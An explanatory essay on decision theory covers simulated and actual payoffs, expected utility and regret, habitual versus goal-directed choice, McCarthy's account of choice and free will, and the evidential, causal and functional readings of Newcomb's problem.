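# Simulated and actual payoffs: how an agent can judge its options by a model before it acts

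## What is the difference between a simulated payoff and an actual one?

A simulated payoff is the number an agent's model assigns to an option before the agent acts. An actual payoff is what the agent gets from the option it takes. People use simulated payoffs when they choose a route, a job or a meal. A chess program uses them when it evaluates thousands of positions that will never appear on the board. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, is largely about how to compute and compare simulated payoffs.

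An agent, here, is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a program. An option is an act the agent treats as open to it while deciding. An outcome is a way things may turn out if the agent takes the option, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent (philosophers and economists usually say "utility"). A model is whatever the agent consults to work out what an option would lead to, such as a theory, a computer program or an imagined scene. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.25 in rain thinks rain is about as likely as drawing a heart from a full pack of cards.

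### Options and expected utility

Of these terms, "option" needs the most explanation. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, compares a person who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker who comes to a junction. The person who falls will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas the hiker's beliefs and desires lead her to a decision, which determines whether she turns left or right. In the sense that matters for decision theory, an agent can do something if some decision available to it would bring the act about. The agent need not be exempt from the laws of nature. It may also treat an act as open when it is not, as when the hiker's left-hand path ends at a washed-out bridge.

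It also matters how the agent describes the act to itself. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a shrub and wants to try a berry, but suspects that the shrub is a tutsan, which Schwarz takes to be poisonous. In fact it is a blueberry, so eating a berry from it *is* eating a blueberry. But if she enters "eat a blueberry" into her calculation, she leaves out the risk of poison, and the act gets a good score even if she is nearly certain that the shrub is a tutsan. She has to evaluate "eat a berry from this shrub" instead. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, avoided this problem by treating an option as a function that assigns an outcome to each way the world might be: a pleasant snack if the shrub is a blueberry, a poisoning if it is a tutsan. Richard Jeffrey, a later theorist, treated an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, and Schwarz follows him.

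Given a list of options, the standard advice is to take the one with the highest expected utility. In Jeffrey's version the expected utility of an option X is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O/X)

where O is a possible outcome, U(O) is its payoff, and Cr(O/X) is the agent's credence that O will come about given that it takes X. The sign Σ means that the agent adds up the products for all the possible outcomes. Causal decision theory, a rival to Jeffrey's, uses instead the agent's credence in O on the supposition that X *were* done. For most everyday choices the two give the same number.

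The world affects this formula only through the agent's credences. If those credences come from a model, EU(X) is the simulated payoff of X. If we replace them with the true chances, the same sum gives the expected payoff, which is what X would yield on average over many occasions like this one, regardless of the model's figure.

### Two roads to work

A traveller can drive to work by the motorway or by a back road. She wants to get there quickly and cares about nothing else, so let the payoff of a trip be minus its length in minutes. Her model gives 40 minutes for the motorway and 50 for the back road. A small calculation lies behind the first figure. She has credence 0.75 that the motorway is clear, which would mean a drive of 30 minutes, and credence 0.25 that there is a jam, which would mean 70:

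EU(motorway) = 0.75 × (−30) + 0.25 × (−70) = −40

She thinks the back road is equally likely to take 48 or 52 minutes, so its expected payoff is −50. She takes the motorway, but there is a jam this morning and she arrives after 70 minutes. The back road would have taken 52.

Suppose, further, that she has been a little too cheerful about the motorway, and that the true chance of a jam on such a morning is 0.4. The motorway's expected payoff is then 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × (−70) = −46. About the back road she was right. In minutes:

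| | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Her model's figure | 40 | 50 |
| Average under the true chances | 46 | 50 |
| Today | 70 | 52, but nobody drives it |

Her disappointment, which is the simulated payoff of the option she chose minus its actual payoff, is −40 − (−70), or 30 minutes. Her regret is zero. In ordinary speech she may well regret the 18 minutes that the back road would have saved her, but in decision theory the word often has a narrower use, and here it means the expected payoff of the best option minus the expected payoff of the option chosen. The motorway was the best option. She had a slightly wrong model and a bad morning, and she still chose correctly, because the error was too small to change the order of the two roads. (The true chance of a jam would have had to exceed one half for that.)

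Unlike the other figures, the 52 is one that a real traveller would never see. We know it only because the example stipulates it. She could ask a colleague who took the back road that morning, but she would need a model again to judge how her own drive would have compared with his. Because she observes only the road she takes, she is more likely to correct some mistakes than others. If she overrates the motorway, she will find out within a few weeks of driving on it. If the back road really takes 35 minutes and not 50, she may not find out for years, because the motorway looks better every morning and she never tries the back road.

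### A wrong model and bad luck

A poor result can come from a poor model or from bad luck. Suppose someone has to get to an interview by train or taxi. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth nothing. The taxi is certain to be on time, but the fare reduces its payoff to 75. In her model, the train has a 90% chance of being on time, so its simulated payoff is 90, and she takes the train.

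Suppose the true chance is 60%. The expected payoff of the train is then 60, so the taxi was the better option and her regret is 15, even on the six days in ten when the train is on time. Now suppose the model is right and the chance is 90%, but this is the one day in ten when the train is late. Her actual payoff is 0 and her disappointment is 90, but her regret is zero, and she should take the train again if she faces the same choice tomorrow.

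She cannot tell from one late train which of these situations she is in. The delay is some evidence, because its probability was 0.4 if the model was wrong and 0.1 if it was right. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, her credence that the model was wrong should now be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A punctual train would have lowered it only from 0.5 to 0.4. Twenty journeys would give much better evidence, because a train with a 90% chance of punctuality will be on time for about 18 of them and a train with a 60% chance for about 12. The difference matters because an agent should correct a wrong model, but will soon spoil a good one if it rewrites it after every piece of bad luck.

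### Following rules and choosing by consequences

An agent can behave sensibly without simulated payoffs. The traveller might follow the rule "on weekdays, take the motorway" and never think about minutes. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described such an agent as a situation-action machine. It has a stock of rules of the form "in situation X, do A", like a person who looks at a list in his wallet whenever an important decision comes up and does what is on it without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen if it took each of several actions, then chooses according to how much it values the results it anticipates.

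Dennett credited the phrase "choice machine", and the distinction, to Gary Drescher, a theorist of artificial intelligence. In Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), the section heading instead contrasts situation-action machinery with "prediction-value" machinery. "Prediction-value" is perhaps a more helpful label than "choice" because it names the two parts: a prediction of what each act would lead to, and a value for the predicted result. By his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher was using "choice machines", and he counted people among them.

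Psychologists make a similar distinction by experiment. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for calling behaviour goal-directed. The behaviour should reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and the subject should want the outcome at the moment of choice. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (2014) credits this two-part definition to the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. It adds that an agent may not know what its action causes, may misjudge what the result is worth, or may fail to combine the two.

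In the usual test, which *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (2012) describes for rats, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward. The experimenters then make the reward less attractive to the rat, or change the connection between pressing and reward, and give it the lever again while withholding the reward. If the rat soon stops pressing, they class its behaviour as goal-directed and infer that it was choosing based on what pressing leads to. If it keeps pressing, they class the behaviour as habitual. This second conclusion is less certain, because the rat may have a model of the lever that is partly wrong rather than no model at all. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) warns that it is not straightforward to demonstrate that an action is a habit.

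In *The Neuroeconomics of Simple Goal-Directed Choice*, Rangel (2009) describes a habit system that retrieves from memory a value for each action, based on the rewards the action brought in the past, and a goal-directed system that computes a value afresh from the outcomes it anticipates. Habit takes less work, and with enough experience in a stable setting it can arrive at the best choices, but it fails when the results of actions change quickly. If the motorway closes for resurfacing, a traveller who follows her usual weekday rule drives to a closed junction, while one who uses a model and has heard about the closure changes one entry and gets a new answer the same morning.

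The terms "situation-action machine" and "choice machine" seem better treated as names for two ways of choosing, either of which the same agent may use, than as names for two classes of creature. According to Reason's *Freedom Evolves*, a review of Dennett's book of that name, Dennett held that amoebas, birds and most other animals are situation-action machines and that people are choice machines. The psychologists' evidence does not fit that division well. *Hierarchical Action Control* reports goal-directed action in a variety of species, and Rangel counts a rat that picks between two levers for different rewards as facing the same type of problem as a shopper choosing a cereal. Rangel also describes a habitual and a goal-directed system in the same brain, where both can be active in a single decision.

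### What choosing by a model demands

An agent that chooses by simulated payoffs must be able to consider an act without doing it, and even without expecting to do it. In his talk, Drescher pictures an agent in a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will happen. The agent is between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would fall if it moved towards the cliff, so it goes the other way. The fall was never going to happen in that world, but the agent still benefited from reasoning about it.

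The agent's model must also match the world. Drescher claims that an agent does better by this method than by acting at random or resigning itself to fate, if it *correctly* anticipates what its acts would lead to. The claim fails without that condition, because a traveller whose figures had no connection with the roads would do no better by comparing them than by tossing a coin. Dennett, in the interview, describes a person who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm. She can hope to time her run by learning the pattern of the lightning, but if the strikes are entirely random, no amount of simulation will improve her timing.

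## How can an agent consider an act it may never perform?

It is odd that Drescher's agent, between the fruit and the cliff, should gain anything by thinking about a fall that was never going to take place. The traveller who chooses between the motorway and the back road is in the same position if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. On a morning when she takes the motorway, she was always going to take it. Yet she had a figure of 50 minutes for the back road, and the figure was about something. (Determinism makes the puzzle sharper but does not create it. In an undetermined world, too, she will drive only one of the roads.)

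John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an answer that fits into a few lines of logic.

### Greedy John

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the mechanism of choice into two parts. The first part computes the available actions and their consequences. The second part picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers, and does it. He writes both parts in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, in which a situation is a state of things at a moment. The basic formula is

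s′ = Result(e, s)

which means that s′ is the situation that results when event e occurs in situation s. An agent's actions are events of this kind. Several different events may be possible in s, and each has its own result. Since nothing in these equations settles which of the events occurs, the theory branches at s like a tree.

McCarthy then adds a way to state that an event does occur:

Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

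If e occurs in s, the next situation is the one that e results in. Each statement about what occurs cuts away some branches, and a set of them that covers every situation leaves a single line. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, McCarthy needs one definition and one axiom:

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), otherwise a2

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

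By the axiom, whichever action the definition picks out is the one that occurs.

His example is a man called greedy John, who is in situation S0 and can do A1 or A2. A1 leads to S1, where John has $2 million, and A2 leads to S2, where he has $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Result(A1, S0) = S1 and Result(A2, S0) = S2.
2. John has more money in S1 than in S2, so he prefers S1.
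3. Therefore Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1.
4. Therefore John does A1 in S0.

S2 never occurs, but the derivation needs it because without the line about A2, John has nothing to compare with S1 at the second step.

It may look as if McCarthy has put two incompatible theories together, one on which John's future is open and one on which it is not. But the branching theory is only a function that assigns a situation to each action. A shop's price list gives a price for a coat that nobody will ever buy. The list does not imply that somebody will buy the coat, and it is no less accurate because nobody does. There would be a contradiction only if the theory made both S1 and S2 the next situation after S0, and it does not. So when John considers A2, what he evaluates is S2, an item in his model. (McCarthy adds that such an item is only an approximate situation and not a full state of the world.)

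McCarthy used two actions to keep the formula short. He thought that more actions, or a Result function that gave probabilities, would not change the nature of the theory. He also considered a version in which the actor prefers one action to another without comparing their results. He doubted this version because he could not see how to represent an ordinary preference between actions except as a preference between the situations they lead to.

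### Looking ahead and looking up

Two programs can make the same moves even though only one of them considers its options as John does. The usual tic-tac-toe program considers its possible moves and what would follow from each. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store a move for each one in a table, and the program would only have to look it up. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, built chess programs of this sort for endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy counts only programs that consider their moves as choosing. Whether a system chooses in his sense depends on its internal structure, so someone who watched only the games could not tell which program was choosing.

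Somebody has to fill in the table, though, and the natural way to do it is to work out where each move leads. The table then stores the results of comparisons made earlier and somewhere else. If the rules were reversed so that three in a row loses, a programmer could change what the look-ahead program counts as a win, and it would play the new game, but the table would still give moves for the old one. A rat with a fixed habit similarly keeps pressing a lever for a reward it no longer wants.

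McCarthy draws the same line between a reflex and a decision. An animal with no blink reflex will now and then injure its eye. If its descendants evolve the reflex, they avoid many of these injuries without comparing anything. An animal that weighs up whether to push through a thorny bush, with the danger to its eyes on one side and some advantage on the other, would be choosing. (He doubted that animals often do this.)

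### What "could" means in a search

John "could" take A2, in some sense of the word, although the axioms entail that he will not. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains this sense by describing a simple planner. The programmer gives it a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The planner works forward from the start and records each state it finds a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it has a route from San Jose to Berkeley. Once it has recorded the goal, it has a plan, though it has not carried out any of the actions.

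On Yudkowsky's account, "I could bring about some state" means that a chain of actions would lead there from here, if I wanted to take them. The planner starts from its actions, which it treats as reachable without further inquiry, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. For example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, so you can break the window.

He distinguishes this from another use of the word. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that there is some probability of a heart attack. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" is a claim about reachability, and is false for most people. The two uses are easy to confuse because an agent that is still evaluating an act will usually give it at least a small probability. But an act can be reachable and have no probability. A man who stands at the edge of a cliff with no wish to die could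 step off, since his legs work and there is no fence. If his brain is such that he will never choose to, though, there may be no chance that he steps off.

Planning needs the first sense. The man stays back from the edge because he could step off it and the result would be terrible. If he left that step out of his search because he would never take it, he would not evaluate it, and he would lose his reason for staying back.

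Yudkowsky goes further and denies that anyone can write a decision algorithm that works by directly outputting the only action it can output. This is too strong as a general claim, because the tic-tac-toe table comes very close to doing that. But it is right about an agent in a situation for which nobody has worked out the answer beforehand. Such an agent can only discover which act it prefers by assuming each of several acts in turn and working out what follows.

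*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gave an exact definition of the same idea, which McCarthy revised in *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000). To find out what a machine can do, we disconnect its output wires from the rest of the system and send in whatever signals we like instead. In McCarthy's example, three small machines run in step. One is a counter that starts at 0 and at each tick adds what the other two send it. No signal is negative, so the counter never goes down. At the first tick machine 1 sends a 2 and machine 3 sends nothing, so the counter goes to 2 and will never show 1. If we cut machine 1's wire and send a 1 instead, the counter does show 1. Machine 1 therefore can put the counter at 1, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because whatever we send along its wire, the 2 from machine 1 takes the counter past 1 at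 the first tick.

### From simulation to action

An agent simulates an act when it gives the act to its model and compares the predicted result with those of other acts. It commits to an act when it sends the act to whatever moves its limbs. If it sent every act it considered to its limbs, it could not consider walking off a cliff without doing it. In McCarthy's formulas, Result(A2, S0) appears only as something John may or may not prefer, and the expression for what John does contains only the action that the comparison selects.

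A simulation is also different from a forecast. The agent between the fruit and the cliff worked out where a move towards the cliff would lead, and its conclusion remains correct although it never makes the move. A prediction that it would fall would have been wrong. Drescher points out in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* that this reasoning ensures that the fall does not happen. The agent compares the fall with the fruit, scores the fruit higher, and moves towards it. Without the simulated fall in the comparison, only luck or some reflex would keep it from the edge.

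People simulate only some reachable acts at length. McCarthy notes that they often begin by discarding actions with obviously bad consequences and then use "can" only for those that remain. Someone asked about a discarded action may reply that she could do it but really can't, for one reason or another. She is using "can" in two senses, and both are legitimate, because the action was reachable but she ruled it out after a brief look at its consequences.

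### The fatalist objection

A fatalist thinks that if the future is already fixed, there is no point in choosing. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* includes an example by the writer Chris Leong, in which a student with a test on Friday is considering whether to study or go to the beach. She reasons that the universe is deterministic and the outcome has been fixed since the start of time, so she may as well not study.

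The student's premise is that exactly one mark will come about, but her conclusion requires that the mark be the same whichever she does. In McCarthy's notation, Result(study, s) and Result(beach, s) would have to contain the same mark, and determinism does not imply that. If her model gives 70 for studying and 40 for the beach, determinism changes neither number. It implies only that she will never see one of them. As Drescher says, inalterability "does not imply ... futility".

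Sometimes all of an agent's options lead to the same result. A person who has fallen out of a helicopter hits the ground whatever she decides, and a student who has already handed in her paper cannot improve it by worrying. Resignation is then reasonable because the agent has compared the options and found no difference between them. The fatalist tries to reach the same conclusion in every case without comparing the options.

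A better reply for the fatalist is that whether the student studies is fixed, and so is every step of her deliberation, so perhaps the deliberation merely accompanies an act that was coming anyway. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested this, using the example of a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another reader answered that the child's hands have no effect on the character, whereas what a person's brain does almost always causes what her body does.

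This disagreement is about cause and effect, and one can check it without first deciding whether determinism is true. List (2024) gives a suitable test in *Can AI systems have free will?*. A mental state, such as an intention, makes the difference to an act if the agent would not act that way without it, and would still act that way with it in other, similar circumstances. The child on autoplay fails the test because the game goes on the same way whichever buttons he presses. John passes because, if A1 led to $500,000 instead of $2 million, the axioms would entail that he does A2. For a real person, the answer will vary from act to act, since she blinks whatever she thinks about it, but whether she applies for a new job depends on what she thinks.

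Reasoning with a fatalist can be useful even though her resignation is as fixed as everything else. An argument she hears can be part of what fixes her belief, just as an evening of study can be part of what fixes her mark. Drescher compares choosing with adding up a list of numbers. The numbers determine the total before anyone starts, but the addition still takes place, and a cashier still may not write whatever total she likes on the bill.

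So the fatalist gives the student no reason to go to the beach. But suppose she goes anyway, and was always going to. Nothing so far shows that she could have stayed at home and studied, except in Yudkowsky and McCarthy's sense of "could".

### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Many philosophers think this sense is not enough. Knowles (2025) sets out their main argument, the consequence argument, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and a past state of the world entail how the agent acts. The agent cannot change the past or break the laws, so she cannot do anything else. Someone who accepts this argument is an incompatibilist about free will and determinism. McCarthy was a compatibilist, which means he thought an agent can have free will even if determinism is true.

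An incompatibilist can accept every line of the derivation about greedy John and still say that it explains only why choice *feels* open. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *The Ultimate Source* (2008), does trace the feeling of freedom to the agent's ignorance of what it will decide and to a planning algorithm that labels its options as reachable. But a man who does not know that his door is locked also feels free to leave the room. Knowles, a compatibilist himself, agrees that genuine freedom cannot be something that rests on ignorance and that we would have no use for once we knew more.

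One can reply, first, that reachability does not depend on ignorance, even if the feeling does. The man in the locked room is wrong to think he can leave, because no movement of his arms and legs would get him out. Conversely, an engineer who knows that machine 1 will send a 2 can still correctly say that it can put the counter at 1. She finds this out by cutting the wire, and her knowledge of what the machine will do does not affect the result.

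Yudkowsky's clause "if I wanted" is harder to defend. Knowles describes someone who has been made unwilling to go for a walk by a manipulator using hypnosis or an implant. It may be true that she would go if she wanted to, but she is not free to go, because she is not free to want to. Philosophers have often used such cases to argue that "she could have" means more than "she would have, if she had wanted".

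List looks for real alternatives at the level at which we describe agents by their beliefs, goals and choices. A full description of the circuits or neurons may allow only one possible future while this coarser description allows several, and he holds that the coarser one is what matters for free will. This may be true of people, but it does not give greedy John real alternatives, because McCarthy describes him at the coarse level from the start, by his options and preferences, and there is still only one thing he will do. Knowles makes a related argument that, if List were right, discovering deterministic laws of behaviour would be a disaster for the behavioural sciences, whereas researchers would presumably just try to find out what the laws were.

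Knowles's own proposal seems the best that the compatibilist has. When we ask what an agent could have done, we should hold fixed everything outside her will, down to the smallest physical detail, but leave her desires, values and intentions unspecified. If more than one act is possible given all that, she had an alternative. He illustrates this with Freddy, who is buying an ice cream from a van. The flavours in the van determine Freddy's options, and his tastes then determine which one he takes. It would be strange for his tastes to determine his options too, since he would then have nothing to choose between. Similarly, A1 and A2 are on John's list before his greed is considered. The proposal also correctly implies that the hypnotised woman cannot go for the walk, because the hypnotist is outside her will and we therefore hold the hypnosis fixed.

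McCarthy's test gives the opposite result for her, because when he cuts an agent's output wires, he also disconnects it from whoever is controlling it. I doubt this counts against either of them, since they want the word for different purposes.

Knowles wants to know whether the woman is free, but an agent making a decision wants to know what each act would yield. The woman's model may correctly estimate the payoff of the walk, even though the hypnotist has interfered with how she uses that estimate.

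An incompatibilist will answer that Knowles has changed the subject. The student's actual desires come from a past she did not choose. If we leave them unspecified, we learn what somebody in her position could have done, which may not be what *she* could have done. Knowles grants that holding the whole situation fixed is a reasonable default until someone gives a reason to leave part of it out. But he denies that possibility becomes more real as we hold more facts fixed. If we hold all of them fixed, past and future, only what actually happens remains possible, whether or not determinism is true. He also points out that "Anyone in those circumstances would have done the same" is a good excuse if the circumstances are external. If they include the speaker's own character, it amounts to "anyone exactly like me would have done the same", which sounds more like a confession than an excuse.

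He points out a limit to his own proposal. Suppose a chemical reaction in outer space has an even chance of going either way. Given everything outside my will, it is possible that I act and the reaction goes one way, and also possible that I act and it goes the other, but I have no choice about the reaction. So an open alternative is not sufficient for a free choice, though it may be necessary.

McCarthy noticed that "can" becomes narrower as we move the cut between agent and environment further into the agent. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut at an imagined organ of will, what he knows counts as well, so he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number if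 he doesn't know it. In the narrowest sense, a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy called this sense superfluous, and it is superfluous for an agent that is deciding, because it would leave the agent only one option, which the agent could not identify until it had decided.

An agent can therefore deliberate without first settling the dispute about free will. An incompatibilist who is late for work compares the motorway with the back road as anyone else would, and her views on determinism do not make her estimates more or less accurate. Her estimates do depend on what her model holds fixed when it replaces one road with the other. McCarthy's test changes the agent's output and leaves the rest of the system connected as it was. Drescher thinks that an agent should sometimes also vary things that its act cannot cause, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted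 the choice and filled a box accordingly.

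## What does a model hold fixed when it supposes an act?

Suppose the traveller hears the same traffic bulletin as several thousand other commuters and thinks about it much as they do. If she takes the motorway, most of them have probably taken it too, and a jam is likely. But her own car makes no difference to the traffic, so it is not obvious what figure her model should give for the motorway.

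Say that her credence in a jam is 0.25, as before, but 0.6 on the condition that she takes the motorway. With the first number, the motorway averages 40 minutes and beats the back road's 50. With the second, it averages 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 54 minutes, and the back road wins. Her arithmetic is correct and her beliefs about the roads are the same in both calculations. To get 40, she supposes that her own car is on the motorway and leaves the rest of the traffic as she believes it to be, whereas to get 54 she also revises her opinion of the traffic to fit that supposition.

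Every simulated payoff depends on a choice of this kind about what stays fixed. The philosopher Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a general formula that most decision theories can accept. In the notation used so far, it is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Crₓ(O)

where Crₓ(O) is the agent's credence in the outcome O under the supposition that it does X. The theories disagree about what Crₓ is.

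### Conditioning and intervening

An agent that supposes an act evidentially treats the act as news. It uses Jeffrey's Cr(O/X), the probability it assigns to each outcome O given that it does X. Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected value under these probabilities.

When an agent supposes an act causally, it changes the act and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper expressed this with counterfactuals. In their account, Crₓ(O) is the agent's credence that O would come about if it did X. According to David Lewis, such a counterfactual describes a situation in which history runs as it actually did until shortly before the act, a tiny departure from the ordinary laws then makes the agent do X, and those laws hold again afterwards. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, uses diagrams in which arrows run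 from causes to effects. To intervene on an act, he deletes every arrow that leads into it, sets the act directly, and follows the arrows that lead out. McCarthy did much the same when he cut a machine's output wire and sent in a signal of his own.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two readings so that they differ in a single term. Let s be a state of the world that the act cannot influence, such as the traffic, and let U(X, s) be the payoff of doing X in that state. Slightly simplified, the formulas are

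Evidential: EU(X) = Σ Cr(s/X) × U(X, s)

Causal: EU(X) = Σ Cr(s) × U(X, s)

The readings can therefore give different figures only when an act is a sign of something it does not affect. On most mornings the traveller learns nothing new about the traffic from her choice of road, so both formulas give the same figure.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which the two figures differ greatly. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in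 the boxes.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If payoffs are simply dollars, the evidential values are

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The same c appears on both lines, because her choice cannot influence what is in the box:

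EU(one box) = c × 1,000,000

EU(both) = c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever c is. Nozick supported this verdict by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees there, he would want the agent to take both.

With the same sums of money, the evidential reading favours one box even if the predictor is much less accurate than this, as long as its accuracy is above 50.05%. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could reach a useful level of accuracy today by sorting people into categories and relying on statistical patterns in how each category chooses. He thinks one should clearly take both boxes in such a case. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured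 two boxes in the original problem and 21.3% favoured one.

### Against the evidential reading

The usual complaint about evidential supposition is that it makes an agent avoid bad news when it could be avoiding bad results. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Suppose petting it is worth 1, the parasite costs 20, and her credence that she has the parasite is 0.6 if she pets the kitten and 0.1 if she doesn't. The evidential value of petting is 1 − 12 = −11, and that of refusing is −2, so she refuses. But refusing doesn't cure anyone. If she has the parasite she keeps it, and she has missed the kitten as well. On the causal reading, petting is better by 1 whatever her credence in the parasite. (Older versions of the example have a lesion that causes both smoking and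 cancer.)

Ellery Eells defended the evidential reading with an argument now called the tickle defence. The parasite can influence a careful chooser only by making her want to pet the kitten, and she can notice that want before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, the act itself gives her no further evidence about the parasite, so she may as well pet the kitten. This is a good reply when the agent knows her own desires well. But Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that an evidential theory built on this defence takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which counts against the defence for anyone who likes the usual evidential verdict of taking only one.

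### Against the causal reading

People who follow the causal reading usually leave with $1,000, and they can foresee this. They often answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, so nobody should blame them for being rational. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher compares this with an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He finds the excuse suspect because the chooser in Newcomb's problem, unlike the exam candidate, knows what will be rewarded before she answers. A causal theorist can reply that this knowledge was useful only before the prediction, which has already been made when she chooses.

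The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that is harder to answer. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, implies that you will not raise your arm now. Kment gives these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You are certain that determinism is true, and you are betting on P, a proposition about the past. If you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose a dollar. If you keep it down, P must be true and you win a dollar. It seems obvious that you should keep it down. But you cannot influence the past, so on the causal reading you hold P fixed, and raising your arm is then $9 better whether P is true or false. The causal theorist therefore raises her arm and is certain to lose, whereas in Newcomb's problem she could at least say that there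 was a chance of $1,001,000.

Kment accepts the objection and repairs the causal reading. His agent still holds fixed the facts that her decision does not affect, but she evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. She should therefore combine the results of the evidential and causal formulas, weighting the evidential result by her credence that those facts already determine what she does and the causal result by her credence that they don't. This gives the right answer about the bet, because it excludes the top left box of the table. But Kment's theory departs from the usual causal answers in some versions of Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep those answers.

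### Supposing a different output

Drescher would take only the opaque box. He defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then, by the laws of physics, leads to his raising his right hand now. If he wants the universe to have had that property, he only has to raise his hand. He does not change or cause anything in the past, but in a deterministic world he has as much choice about the property as about his hand. On this view, he keeps his arm down in Ahmed's bet and collects his dollar. The contents of the opaque box depend on a past state in the same way. If the agent were to take one box, the earlier state would have been one that leads to her taking one box, and the predictor, who examined that state, would have filled the opaque box.

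Drescher admits that he offers intuitions about test cases and no formal theory of the relation that his argument needs. Yudkowsky and Soares, who count him among their predecessors, give a more definite account. A functional decision theorist supposes that her decision *procedure* gives a different output, and then changes whatever else depends on what that procedure computes. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048, they will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. Anyone who supposes that the sum came out differently has to change both displays. An accurate predictor has, in effect, a second calculator that computes the agent's decision. Roughly,

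Functional: EU(X) = Σ Cr(s, if my procedure were to output X) × U(X, s)

In Newcomb's problem this gives the evidential numbers, 990,000 and 11,000. In the kitten example it gives the causal verdict, because the parasite computes nothing and so stays fixed when the agent supposes a different output. The traveller's case depends on why the other commuters' choices match hers. The functional figure for the motorway is about 54 minutes if they match because the others reason as she does, and 40 minutes if they and she merely happen to like motorways on the same days.

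Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction between predictors and parasites with a test that a causal theorist can run on herself. She would readily make a binding promise to take one box if she could do so before the predictor made its prediction, but she would refuse to make a binding promise to give up smoking in the lesion case, since it would do nothing for her health. So she too thinks the cases differ. But she will add that the first promise works by ordinary causation, because the predictor has not yet examined her, and that this no longer holds once the boxes are on the table.

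The functional and evidential readings lead to different choices when both boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version of the problem, the predictor simulates what the agent would do if she saw a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. Suppose the agent sees the million. Her choice then gives no further evidence about what the box contains, so on the evidential reading, as on the causal one, she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares all say she should take only the large box.

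| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten | refuse | pet | pet |
| Opaque box | take one | take both | take one |
| Both boxes transparent, million in view | take both | take both | take one |

Many philosophers regard the bottom right entry as a refutation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who takes one box here ends up with a million and that most of those who take both end up with $1,000. He denies that this makes one-boxing rational, since anyone who sees the boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. The functional theorist replies that someone who would take both almost never gets to see the million. That is true, and it shows that being a one-boxer is advantageous. A causal theorist can agree, and would gladly become one beforehand. But it does not yet show that someone already looking at the million has a reason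 to leave $1,000 behind.

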